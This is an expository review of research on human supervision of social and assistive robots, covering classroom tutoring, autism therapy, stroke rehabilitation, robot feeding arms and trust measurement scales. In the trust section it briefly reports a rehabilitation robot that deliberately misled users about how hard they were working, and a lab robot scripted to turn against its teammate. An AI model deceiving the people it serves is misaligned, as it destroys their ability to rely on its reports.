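Senft and colleagues ran the study in two primary schools in Plymouth, England, with 75 children aged 8 to 10. In the game, the child had to keep ten animals alive by dragging them to their food. Each child played four rounds and took a test on what eats what before, halfway through and afterwards. There were three versions of the robot, with 25 children each:

- The passive robot explained the game and then gave no help.
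- The supervised robot learned from its teacher as it went along, from the first child to the twenty-fifth.
- The autonomous robot used what the supervised one had learned. The software now accepted every suggestion after a short delay, with no teacher to veto it.

The teacher was a psychology PhD student who did not know how the algorithm worked or what the researchers expected to find, though she later became one of the paper's authors. She trained the robot in a little over three hours of interaction.

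The autonomous robot copied her fairly well. It used only types of action that she had demonstrated, and its timing after a child fed an animal matched hers for each type that the researchers could compare. However, it did not match how often she used each type. Senft and colleagues suggest that this comes from the learning rule, because some stored cases resemble many moments in the game and so come up repeatedly.

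Children discovered more of the correct pairings of animal and food with the supervised and autonomous robots than with the passive one, and the two active robots did equally well. But the children did not learn more with the active robots. With the passive robot, they gained on average 12% of the knowledge they had lacked at the start, compared with 11% with the supervised robot and 14% with the autonomous one. The data were about seven times more likely if the type of robot made no difference to learning than if it did.

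The autonomous robot matched the supervised robot on the test, but so did a robot that gave no help, which makes its success less impressive than it first looks. Senft and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare what the robot had learned with a hand-written program or with random actions, either of which might have done as well. They did show that someone with no robotics training can teach a robot her way of helping children in an afternoon's worth of sessions, without the robot misbehaving while it learned.

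### The teacher's workload

In Senft and colleagues' study, the numbers of suggestions the teacher accepted, suggestions she refused and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 children. The team had expected her to accept more suggestions and refuse fewer over time.

In one logged minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight suggestions. The teacher accepted two, responded to four by telling the robot to wait, and replaced two with a different action, nearly always within three seconds. She refused one suggestion to congratulate the child, then had the robot congratulate the child a second and a half later, just after another animal had been fed. She seems to have objected to the timing rather than the action. She also replaced a suggested congratulation with a hint, moving the mouse towards the wheat, and the child fed the mouse a few seconds later.

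Her diary helps to explain the numbers. In the first three sessions she cancelled nearly everything, including suggestions she would have liked to allow, because they came too fast to judge. From about the twelfth session she allowed more of them, but she never fully trusted the robot. Late in the study she wrote that it was easy to control, but "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions", even valid ones.

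She also reported that the work got easier, and by then she was sometimes typing notes on a laptop while keeping an eye on the tablet. Senft and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of a lighter workload, but it is also how attention begins to drift. A supervisor who presses the same number of buttons with less thought may be getting more skilled or less careful, and we can't tell which by counting her inputs.

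The teacher therefore did not hand control to the robot gradually, which is how SPARC is meant to work. She kept it until the researchers replaced her with software that approved everything the robot proposed. The children were no worse off on the available measures, so many of her late vetoes may have been unnecessary, at least for the game. But 25 children are too few to reveal rare mistakes, and only one person taught the robot, so a more relaxed teacher might have handed over control sooner.

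People propose robot tutors because schools can't afford one adult per child, but this robot needed an adult with each child while it was learning. That supervision is worthwhile if, after a few hours of teaching, the robot can work alone with hundreds of pupils, but if it always needs a supervisor, that person could tutor the child instead.

### A coach in the gym

*Couch to 5km robot coach* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later project in which a fitness instructor helped design a robot for Couch to 5km, a British health service programme that takes beginners from short runs to running for 30 minutes over nine weeks. The instructor then used SPARC to train the robot while people exercised in a university gym. After 151 training sessions with 10 participants, the robot ran 32 sessions autonomously, and its behaviour was broadly comparable to its behaviour under supervision.

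*LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021), written by three of the researchers behind the two projects, compares the classroom robot with the gym robot. The researchers intended the classroom robot to work alone eventually, but never planned to remove the gym instructor. He left the exercise sessions to the robot as far as possible, gave health advice and helped with stretching outside the sessions, and could resume teaching the robot if it needed it. The three researchers argue that the expert should decide when the robot has learned enough, and that this decision need not be final. They also expect that someone who has watched a robot learn will know its limits and be less likely to trust it too much. That is plausible, though the classroom teacher's diary suggests that seeing a robot's early mistakes can also leave someone trusting it too little.

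### DREAM and autism therapy

Autism therapy is well suited to supervised autonomy because therapists often spend many hours one-to-one with a child, repeating small exercises, and most earlier robots in this field needed a hidden operator. The University of Skövde in Sweden, which coordinated the European project DREAM from 2014 to 2019, said the project aimed to reduce therapists' effort by making the robot more autonomous, always under their supervision.

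*Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which a child sits at a table opposite a NAO robot, in view of three cameras and two Kinect depth sensors. The software estimates where the child is looking, recognises movements such as waving, and tracks the toys on the table. It uses this information to estimate how engaged the child is and how well the exercise is going. The robot follows a script written by therapists. For example, it might show a movement, ask the child to copy it and respond to the attempt. If the child loses interest, the robot pauses the script, tries to regain the child's attention and then resumes. The therapist sees each proposed action on a screen and can reject it and choose another. The project also developed SPARC, a method for the robot to learn from these corrections.

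The therapist is there partly because the software often misreads the child's facial expressions. In real sessions it identified only 64% of them correctly, partly because children tend to show several emotions at once. A therapist in the room can see that a child is upset, so she has the knowledge that effective oversight requires.

Four therapists who had used the system for about six months rated it 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness. They said automatic detection of the children's behaviour made their work easier, but they wanted more accurate detection and a simpler screen. Their ratings of how easy the system was to learn ranged from 2 to 5.

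### The 2025 trials

The main clinical results come from two randomised trials of robot-assisted therapy for imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). David, Baxter and colleagues reported them in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*, published in *Science Robotics* in December 2025. In the first trial, 69 children, aged 4.4 on average, attended 12 sessions in a clinic. In the second, 63 children, aged 5.9 on average, attended five sessions with a simpler, portable set-up meant for schools and homes. Outcomes from the robot sessions were equivalent to those from standard therapy in both trials. In the clinic trial, children were also significantly more engaged with the robot. ArcaMax reports that the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact.

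"Equivalent" is a stronger claim than "not significantly different". An ordinary trial may find no significant difference simply because it had too few children to detect one. In an equivalence trial, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter (the margin), and they claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points on a scale of social skills, and the robot group does half a point better. If the confidence interval runs from 1 point worse to 2 points better, the treatments are equivalent. If it runs from 4 points worse to 5 points better, the difference is still not significant, but the result is inconclusive.

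In a trial of 69 children split into two groups of similar size, the 90% confidence interval usually used to test equivalence extends about 0.4 standard deviations either side of the observed difference, though adjusting for the children's initial scores may narrow it. A trial of this size can therefore rule out a large disadvantage for the robot, but not a small one.

Two treatments can also have equivalent results because neither has much effect. ArcaMax reports that the researchers cautioned about the lack of a control group. Young children's social skills develop even without therapy, so it is hard to know how much of their progress the therapy caused. An interim analysis by Cao and colleagues had found that imitation and turn-taking improved with both the robot and the human partner, while joint attention did not.

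A human therapist supervised the robot in the trials, according to the press release in Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, and the trials compared this with conventional therapy. The results support using a supervised robot in place of some conventional therapy. The main limitation for the question of supervision is that no group had an unsupervised robot, so the trials cannot show how much the supervision contributed.

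They also leave it unclear how much work the robot saves. HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* quotes David and colleagues on "reducing the human workload that traditional therapies impose". But in the DREAM sessions that Cao and colleagues describe, an extra adult helped the child whether the partner was a robot or a human. The robot replaced the adult who played the partner, but somebody still had to watch the screen. Unless one person can both help the child and watch the screen, the clinic needs as many staff as before.

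### When the therapist controls the robot

A robot may be useful in therapy without choosing its own actions. *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in the Netherlands that randomly assigned children aged 3 to 8 to three groups, of whom 73 started treatment. Pivotal response treatment uses a child's own interests to encourage communication, and teaches parents to do the same at home. One group received it over 20 weekly sessions. A second received the same treatment with a NAO robot for the first 15 minutes of each of the 14 parent–child sessions. The third received the clinic's usual care. The therapist controlled the robot throughout, including its prompts and rewards.

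At the end of treatment, parents' and teachers' ratings of social communication did not differ significantly between the three groups. Three months later, parents in the robot group reported clearly greater improvement than parents in either of the other groups. Teachers still saw no difference, and neither did psychiatrists who rated the children's overall functioning without knowing which treatment each child had received. The robot group did do better on one blinded measure, a standard assessment of autism symptoms at the end of treatment. In that group, 64% of children had moved to a lower severity category, compared with 14% of those who had the same treatment without a robot and 22% of those who had usual care.

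These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot, and may have expected more from it. Only one therapist, who was also one of the lead authors, learned to control the robot, so the benefit could have come from her rather than from the NAO. If the robot did help, it did so with almost no operational autonomy, so the reason to make such a robot more autonomous would be to save the therapist effort, which this trial did not set out to do.

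### How rare full autonomy is

Therapists remain closely involved in other fields too. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* (Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 studies published between 2015 and 2025. In ten, a therapist led the sessions, and nine mixed therapist control with some autonomy. Two were fully autonomous or did not specify the level of autonomy. These counts add up to 21, so at least one study must appear twice. Even the robots that the review rates as highly autonomous needed a caregiver's input to track progress or personalise the therapy.

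In many of the mixed studies, nobody vetoed individual actions. With one system, NAOTherapist, clinicians adapt the plan to the child, and the robot then runs the exercises by itself. This is closer to setting an agenda than to supervised autonomy.

Hardly anyone has tested full autonomy, so its rarity doesn't show that it fails. Most of the studies were small pilots or technical trials, and only one was a randomised controlled trial. More evidence about robots in the home may come from a study whose launch Chronicle.lu (2025) reported. In it, a humanoid called QTrobot leads a development programme for young autistic children in 69 families' homes. The study is due to finish by the end of 2026.

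### Withdrawing supervision by stages

More practice seems to help stroke patients recover the use of an arm, but there are too few therapists to supervise it all. *Progressive Transition From Supervised to Unsupervised Robot-Assisted Therapy After Stroke* (Devittori, Ranzani and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for withdrawing the therapist step by step. The patient's fingers are strapped to two motorised handles on a robot called the ReHapticKnob. Patients use it to practise grasping and forearm rotation, for example by feeling virtual objects and identifying them by length or stiffness.

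In the first week, a therapist teaches the patient to use the robot in five 45-minute sessions. In the second, the therapist stays in the room but helps only if asked or if something looks unsafe. She then uses a checklist to assess whether the patient can do each exercise correctly, get into position and train safely alone. Patients who pass train unsupervised for two weeks, as much or as little as they like. The others have another week with the therapist in the room and then try again.

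*Unsupervised robot-assisted rehabilitation after stroke* (Devittori, Dinacci and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Twelve of the 13 patients went on to train alone, one of them after an extra week because of trouble fastening the straps. Those who completed both unsupervised weeks did an average of 360 minutes of extra therapy, with individual totals ranging from 197 to 609 minutes. They got about as many exercises right as they had with the therapist present, and there were no adverse events.

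The thirteenth patient never passed. This patient often pressed too hard on the handles, so the robot locked them as a precaution and somebody had to come and help before the exercise could continue. The patient also had the lowest cognitive score of the group. The researchers had already excluded people with moderate to severe cognitive deficits or severe arm pain, but they suggest that their cognitive threshold may still have been too low.

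Twelve patients are too few to establish that training without supervision is safe. Even if about one in five patients would have an accident over two weeks, a group of 12 would have a roughly 7% chance of having none. But the patients still had some protection after the therapist stopped supervising them. The robot adjusted the difficulty of the exercises and locked its handles under excessive force, and there was an emergency call system beside it.

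The stroke checklist tests the patient, whereas SPARC relies on the teacher's impression of the robot. A school could combine the two. Before leaving a tutoring robot to work alone, the teacher could record for several sessions which of her vetoes prevented harm and which only reflected her taste. If nearly all were a matter of taste, her constant attention would be hard to justify. If even a few prevented a child from being upset or misled, the robot would not be ready to work alone.

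She would also need to consider who takes over from her. An adult recovering from a stroke can often tell when an exercise hurts, stop and call for help, so the patient can supervise the robot. A young child can't do this in the same way, so even a tutoring robot that has passed every test may need an adult within earshot.

The next step for stroke patients is to train at home. In *Feasibility of post-stroke hand rehabilitation supported by a soft robotic hand orthosis*, eight people had nine supervised sessions in a clinic with a motorised hand support, then used it at home for two weeks without supervision. *Technology-Assisted Rehabilitation Gym for at-home Training (TARGeT) for stroke survivors* describes a planned study using a portable successor to the ReHapticKnob. Patients at home will have no clinic staff nearby if the handles lock, so the checklist will need to cover what to do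 next.

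## How can a disabled person and an assistive robot share control?

A robotic arm that picks up a cup is harder to control than the handles stroke patients practise on, which move in only a few ways. Its hand can move forwards, sideways and up, turn about three axes, and open and close its fingers, which makes seven movements to command. A joystick commands two at once and a head switch only one, so without help the user has to keep changing modes, first moving the hand, then turning it, then closing the fingers. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a participant who already had access to such an arm said that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes.

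Shared autonomy reduces the work of controlling the robot. The robot predicts what the user is reaching for and performs the parts of the movement that are tedious to command. The user keeps steering, which shows whether the prediction was right.

### Guessing the goal

The robot starts with a list of possible goals, usually the objects its camera can see, and a prior probability for each. Every input from the user then changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

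P(goal | inputs) ∝ P(inputs | goal) × P(goal)

To estimate the probability of each goal given what the user has done, the robot multiplies the goal's prior probability by how likely the user's inputs would be if that were the goal. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

P(inputs | goal) is the difficult term because it requires a model of how people steer. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) assumes that people steer fairly efficiently. Each path to a goal gets a score, such as its length, and the probability of a path falls exponentially as its score rises. Small wobbles therefore barely change the robot's estimate of the goal, but a path that would be a long detour on the way to the cup is strong evidence that the user doesn't want the cup.

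They compared this with picking the object nearest the hand. Their users always reached for the farther of two objects, which was unfair to the nearest-object rule. The path-based method identified the target much earlier, and it still did better after they allowed for this unfairness. It still made mistakes, partly because people steer differently. Some moved one joint at a time, which looks inefficient whatever they are reaching for.

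### A cup and a phone

Suppose a man with a spinal cord injury has a cup and a phone on the table. The cup is 40 centimetres in front of the robot's hand and 30 to the left, and the phone is equally far forward but 30 to the right. He uses his phone more than his cup, so the prior is 60% for the phone and 40% for the cup. Whichever he wants, he pushes the joystick forwards 60% of the time. If he wants the cup, he pushes left 30% of the time and right 5%. If he wants the phone, these two figures swap. (All these numbers are invented.)

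He first pushes forwards, which is equally likely for both goals, so the probabilities don't change. Then he pushes left, which gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the cup and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the phone. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities are now 80% for the cup and 20% for the phone.

The robot now has to turn this estimate into movement. In Dragan and Srinivasa's method, policy blending, it mixes the user's command with its own:

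command = (1 − a) × user input + a × robot action

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence. Here, *a* is the gap between the two probabilities, and the user and the robot each command a speed of 10 centimetres a second. Each push is short, so the distances hardly change.

During the first push, *a* is only 0.2 and the robot favours the phone, so the hand goes forwards almost as commanded but drifts right at 1.2 centimetres a second. After the second push, *a* is 0.6 and the robot's own action is towards the cup, at 6 centimetres a second to the left and 8 forwards. The blend is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 centimetres a second to the left and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 forwards, so the hand heads for the cup even though he pushed only left.

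Now suppose he wanted the phone, and a spasm caused the push to the left. One push to the right corrects the robot's guess. The update gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the cup and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the phone. The phone is again the more likely target, at 60%, so *a* falls back to 0.2 and the hand moves right at 9.2 centimetres a second.

The result would have been worse if the robot had initially given the cup a 99% probability of being the target. After the same push to the right, that probability would still be 94%, *a* would be about 0.89, and the hand would move left at 4 centimetres a second while he pushed right. He would need three pushes before the phone became the most likely target.

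Dragan and Srinivasa measured how much such errors slow people down by having eight students steer a robot arm by moving their own arms. A timid version of the assistance never took over completely, while an aggressive version took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those where the robot guessed wrong took 30 seconds longer than those where it guessed right. The aggressive version was faster for every student when the task was hard and the guess was correct. But wrong guesses slowed it so much that, by their estimate, it saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. In their journal paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they conclude that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

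### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending of this kind helps with one goal at a time, so it has little to offer until one goal stands out. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

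In this example, the robot chooses where to move the hand for the next 10 centimetres, and it aims to minimise distance. The table gives the distance that would remain after that move.

| Next 10 cm | Left to cup | Left to phone | Expected, cup at 40% | Expected, cup at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight forwards | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm |
| Towards the cup | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 44.9 cm | 41.6 cm |
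| Towards the phone | 48.2 cm | 40.0 cm | 43.3 cm | 46.5 cm |

At the start, the best of these moves is straight forwards because it brings the hand closer to both objects, even though the phone is the more likely target. Once the man has pushed left, moving towards the cup becomes worthwhile. The robot can therefore help before it is clear which object he wants.

The full calculation is intractable because it has to account for everything the user might do later. Javdani and colleagues approximate it by assuming that the goal will become known after the next step. A benefit of this assumption is that the robot never moves just to see how the user reacts. The researchers also penalise departures from the user's command and update the probabilities only from the user's inputs. If the hand's movement also counted as evidence, the robot could steer towards the cup and then assign the cup a higher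 probability because the hand was moving there.

Ten people with experience in robotics used both blending and expected-cost assistance to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With expected-cost assistance, they used the joysticks significantly less and were significantly faster, which they noticed. Yet on a scale from 1 (preferring blending) to 7 (preferring expected-cost assistance), they averaged 2.9. This preference for blending was not statistically significant, but the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants felt more in control with blending, and one, who had got quicker with practice, still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

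How people steered may explain some of this. Users who liked the new method let the robot do most of the reaching and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot because it took a route to the right object that they would not have taken.

### Why faster help can leave people less satisfied

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim, Knudsen and colleagues randomly split ten people with spinal cord injuries into two groups, and both practised with a robotic arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group moved and turned the gripper themselves, while the other clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. Most of the participants could presumably have picked up a cup by hand. The arm is meant for wheelchairs, but it stood beside them in the tests, according to an earlier paper by Kim, Hazlett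 and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010).

The automatic mode took much less effort, but the people who used it were not correspondingly more satisfied. On a scale from −3 to +3 for the device's effect on their lives, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. This doesn't show that disabled users prefer manual control, because the gap is far too small with ten people, nobody tried both modes, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem.

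The 2010 account called the automatic mode faster, but the 2012 paper reports that completion times were comparable by the end of the study. The manual group had improved markedly with practice, which a single-session experiment would have missed.

In the 2010 results, lower satisfaction was strongly linked to more clicks in the automatic group (a correlation of −0.90), but the link was much weaker in the manual group (−0.30). People seem to forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's. If so, when a robot takes over a task, users will hold small faults against it that they would have excused in themselves.

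Sharing control also affects the user's sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action oneself. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that more robot autonomy improved task performance but weakened users' sense of agency. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, a study of household robots, however, participants kept a strong sense of agency with a robot that acted by itself, provided they had programmed it themselves. Their sense of agency also depended on whether a third party helped program or operate the robot. When the stakes were high, as in making a snack for a child with allergies, they more strongly preferred robots that gave priority to their control.

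So people may not need to control every centimetre of a movement to feel that the action is theirs. For the man with the cup and the phone, setting an upper limit on *a* might matter more than making the reach another second faster. Seeing which object the robot has selected would also help. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 25 people on a university campus in which feedback about the robot's guess reduced the number of corrections.

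### What people want at the table

Eating is a good test of these preferences because people eat several times a day and have firm opinions about how they do it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues invited ten people with impaired mobility, aged 28 to 57, to be fed fruit by a robot arm holding a fork. Eight more watched videos of an actor and answered questions online.

In the least autonomous version, the user chose the fruit, the angle at which the fork went in, how it approached the mouth and when it did so. In other versions the software made one of the last three choices, and in some trials the researchers deliberately had it make a mistake. Users showed no significant preference between these versions. The paper's title overemphasizes this result, since ten people may be too few to reveal a real difference. Even the least autonomous version planned and carried out every movement, so the study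 provides little evidence about full manual control.

Automating one of the three choices didn't make the meal feel like less effort, plausibly because the person still had to watch the screen and answer the other two prompts. It may be better to automate a whole sequence or none of it.

Preferences varied with impairment. The six people with the most limited movement gave the robot significantly higher ratings than the other four, including for usefulness. One of them, with an injury at the very top of the spine, wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. Preferences probably varied because people who can sometimes manage a fork compare the robot with using their own hand, while those who can't compare it with being fed by someone else.

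Participants' preferences also depended on whether they ate alone. They preferred to command the robot by voice when alone, but rated a screen more highly when they ate with a carer. One complained that speaking to the robot interrupted the conversation, though another found the screen more distracting. Participants also tended to feel safer with a fast robot when alone and a slow one in company, perhaps because they weren't watching the fork while they talked, but this difference was not significant.

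Tiredness probably also affects how much control a person wants. Someone who enjoys steering the robot at lunch may have no patience for it by evening, and making many small head movements is tiring. There is little evidence for this, because feeding studies have tended to measure mental workload rather than fatigue. Even so, the possibility is a reason to let people change the level of help during a meal instead of fixing it when the robot is installed.

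### Ten meals at home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) describes a feeding robot that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues designed with two men with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs), who are also co-authors. The user taps a piece of food in the camera picture, the software proposes an outline of the food, and the arm skewers it and brings it to the user's mouth. At any point the user can pause the arm, send it back or control it directly.

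Five people with motor impairments and one of the co-authors first used the robot to eat meals of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. The robot picked up the food on 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. Once it had a bite, it nearly always brought it to where the person could eat it. A typical bite took between 1 and nearly 2½ minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Participants still rated the robot higher than their carers for control and independence.

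They graded the robot's usability from F to A+. A man who could sometimes feed himself gave it the F and thought it would suit people who couldn't, which fits the pattern in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. But a woman who could also sometimes feed herself gave it a B+.

The same co-author then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, alternating between his bed and his wheelchair. Backlight and reflections interfered with the face detection. A reflection on his forehead once registered as a face, which a carer fixed with a cap. His laptop and mouth-operated joystick also left the arm little room. The robot delivered at least 80% of bites by itself in six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80% by itself in five. He took control for the rest.

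He found a cleverer way to do this than the designers had foreseen. Steering the fork to his mouth took many movements. He changed the arm's resting position so that he could press one button to turn a single joint and bring the fork to his mouth. Sometimes he let the robot move above the food, then paused it and skewered the food himself. He accepted that a meal might take three times as long, because he was no longer frustrated by how somebody else fed him.

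He had hoped to eat while working, but the robot needed too much of his attention, and he types by dictation, which he can't do with his mouth full. He liked the robot best at dinner, when his work and morning care routine were done. The researchers set up the robot before each meal, and one of them monitored its software throughout, so ten successful meals do not show that a household could run it alone. The system also costs about $50,000, compared with $8,625 for Obi, a commercial feeding robot that cannot detect food or faces.

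Some robots now in homes require much less shared control. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is trying out with a couple who both have disabilities. Several times a day, it rolls into the living room to remind the husband, who has dementia, to eat or drink. It also asks whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video if he says yes. He controls whether the session happens, but he and the robot don't have to coordinate their movements, so they avoid most of the difficulties of sharing control of a fork.

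### Overseeing a fork near the face

A person being fed by a robot also oversees it, and she is usually the best placed to do so. For example, she knows before anyone else that she is about to cough, but she may not have a quick way to act on that knowledge.

By default, Nanavati and colleagues' robot waits for the user's approval before each new stage, such as bringing the fork from the plate to the face. Users can turn off these confirmations individually and let the robot proceed based on its camera input. This is sensible because the stages carry different risks. Returning to the plate too early wastes a few seconds, but approaching the face during a cough could hurt someone.

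To confirm or pause the robot's actions, users need an input that still works in an emergency. Users who control the robot by voice or with a mouth joystick can't do so while chewing, and noise can make voice control fail at any time. The robot therefore has a separate emergency stop, a standard accessibility button mounted within the user's reach. A program checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected and that nobody has pressed stop. The arm halts if it receives no all-clear signal for half a second.

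Force limits protect the user when she reacts too late. Near the face, the arm stops if the fork meets more than 1 newton of force, about the weight of a small apple. The limit is roughly 50 newtons for skewering food, because a limit safe for a cheek would be too low to pierce a carrot. But a force limit works only after contact, so it can't keep the fork from reaching an eye. The man who used the robot at home refused to let it approach him by itself when the lighting made face detection unreliable, a judgment that no force limit could have replaced. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also programmed a zone around the face that the arm had to avoid, and kept an operator beside the robot to stop it.

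These protections matter most for people who can't move away. Two of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants had so little neck movement that the robot had to put the food in their mouths. *SPARCS* (Madan, Jenamani and colleagues, 2022) describes a man it calls Morgan, who has been quadriplegic and unable to speak since a stroke. He turns towards his carer when he wants a bite, and he can chew solid food only if it is placed near his lower left molar. A robot that treats any open mouth as a request would misread his signals, and he couldn't call out to stop it.

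His carers know all this, so somebody has to get their knowledge into the robot before the first meal. Carers still had work to do during the ten meals at home. They cooked, checked for dropped food, fetched napkins and refilled the plate. An occupational therapist judged that the man had moved from being dependent at meals to needing supervision, with a carer on standby. That gave a carer time to do the laundry or eat with him, but she couldn't leave the house.

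Carers can also decide whether the robot gets used at all. The man expected them to put it aside and feed him themselves if it took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable.

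## How is trust in a robot measured?

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they infer it from what they can record. The inference can be wrong, since a carer who leaves a feeding robot in its cupboard may distrust it or may just be short of time. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort the measures into three families: what people say about a machine, what they do with it, and how their bodies react to it.

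### What the questionnaires ask

The most cited questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automation in general. Some items concern the system's reliability and integrity, and others concern deception and the likelihood of harm. To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the negative items and combine them with the rest. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust, which is doubtful, because a woman may find her robot dependable and still suspect that it reports on her to her daughter. Kohn and colleagues also note that the checklist is biased towards positive answers and detects differences less well than some other scales.

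Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI was designed to measure people's trust in robots. People estimate percentages, such as how much of the time the robot is reliable. The full version has 40 items and a shorter one has 14. People answer before they meet the robot and again afterwards, which helps separate their expectations from their experience. Researchers can also check an answer like "reliable 80% of the time" against the robot's record.

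In the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), respondents rate how well 16 words or short phrases describe the robot, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). Ullman and Malle (2019) group the items under four headings: reliable (for example "predictable"), capable ("skilled"), ethical ("principled") and sincere ("candid"). The first two make up what later versions call performance trust, and the other two make up moral trust. The second version has 20 items, renames two of the headings and adds a fifth, benevolent, with items such as "kind" and "considerate".

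The headings come from experiments on how people group words. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes one in which 92 people sorted 41 terms into two to six piles and then named the piles. The most common names matched the five headings. But people may distinguish honesty from kindness as ideas and still not separate them when rating a particular robot. In ratings, the five scores tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analysis usually finds only two groups, performance and moral.

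### Reliable but insincere

A single trust score can mislead when it combines ratings of different qualities. *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, mentions a rehabilitation robot that deliberately misled people about how hard they were working so that they would try harder. Someone who found this out could fairly rate the robot 7 for "consistent" and 1 for "candid". The average of 4 would suggest a mediocre robot and hide the fact that it was consistent but dishonest.

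Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, found a similar split in a laboratory. A small humanoid, secretly controlled by an operator, mimed or described words for a participant to guess, with a chocolate at stake. Partway through, the robot became mean and began playing against the participant, its teammate. Moral trust fell significantly compared with the start of the game, but the fall in performance trust was not significant. However, technical faults left usable data from only 14 participants, and the result for performance trust was close to significance (p = 0.07), so participants may also have lost some trust in the robot's competence.

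*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, a much larger study by Ullman and Malle, analysed ratings from 759 people. They read about a robot at work, such as one that picks airport travellers for pat-downs, and then read that its behaviour had changed. In one version its success rate fell from 7 in 10 to 4 in 10, and in another it started to disregard the airport's procedures. Scores for "reliable" and "capable" moved together, as did those for "ethical" and "sincere", but learning that the robot was hiding its real reasons had little effect on any of the scores. The MDMT therefore seems better at separating performance from morality than at isolating sincerity. A later study in Ullman's dissertation found that the separate scores responded to different kinds of information, so scoring the four qualities separately may still prove useful.

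The answers within each heading agree closely, which psychologists call internal consistency. Such agreement is to be expected, because "reliable", "predictable" and "consistent" are near-synonyms, and people would probably rate even a household appliance similarly on all three. It is harder to establish validity, meaning that the scale measures trust at all. The HRI Scale Database's entry on the original MDMT, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), lists a test of consistency but none of validity, and Malle and Ullman agree that more validation is needed.

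### Questions that make no sense for some robots

Some trust questions make little sense for some robots, such as whether a feeding arm is sincere. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues presented people with a fire-evacuation scenario involving a robot that did not look human, and let them mark items from several trust scales as non-applicable. People marked several items this way, including "This robot is principled". The rates changed when the scenario was a game with a humanoid robot, even for items that people had said did not apply to robots in general. Which questions people consider reasonable evidently depends on the particular robot.

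The MDMT lets people mark items "Does Not Fit" and leaves those items out of the average. Suppose a man rates his feeding arm 6 for "ethical" and 6 for "respectable", and ticks "Does Not Fit" for "principled" and "has integrity". His score for the ethical heading is 6. Without that option, he might give the last two 0, which would lower his score to 3, or he might choose the middle of the scale. In either case, researchers could not tell whether he thought the arm lacked integrity or thought the question did not apply to it.

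The "Does Not Fit" option also has a drawback, because two people can both score a robot 6 when one rated two words and the other rated four. Malle and Ullman report that simpler robots get more "Does Not Fit" answers, especially on the moral items. Moral trust scores for a feeding arm and a talking humanoid may therefore be based on different words.

### Why results are hard to compare

Many researchers don't use an established scale to measure trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust in many kinds of robots, including industrial ones, and found that custom questions were the most common method.

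| How the article measured trust | Articles | Share of all 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom questions | 9 | 26.5% |
| Combined measures | 8 | 23.5% |
| Validated tools | 7 | 20.6% |
| Mainly interviews or other self-reports | 3 | 8.8% |
| No measurement (literature reviews) | 7 | 20.6% |

Of the 27 articles that were not literature reviews, a third (9) used custom questions and about a quarter used validated tools alone. Some of the studies that combined measures also included validated scales, so the total share using them is somewhat higher. Ten of the 34 articles gave no definition of trust.

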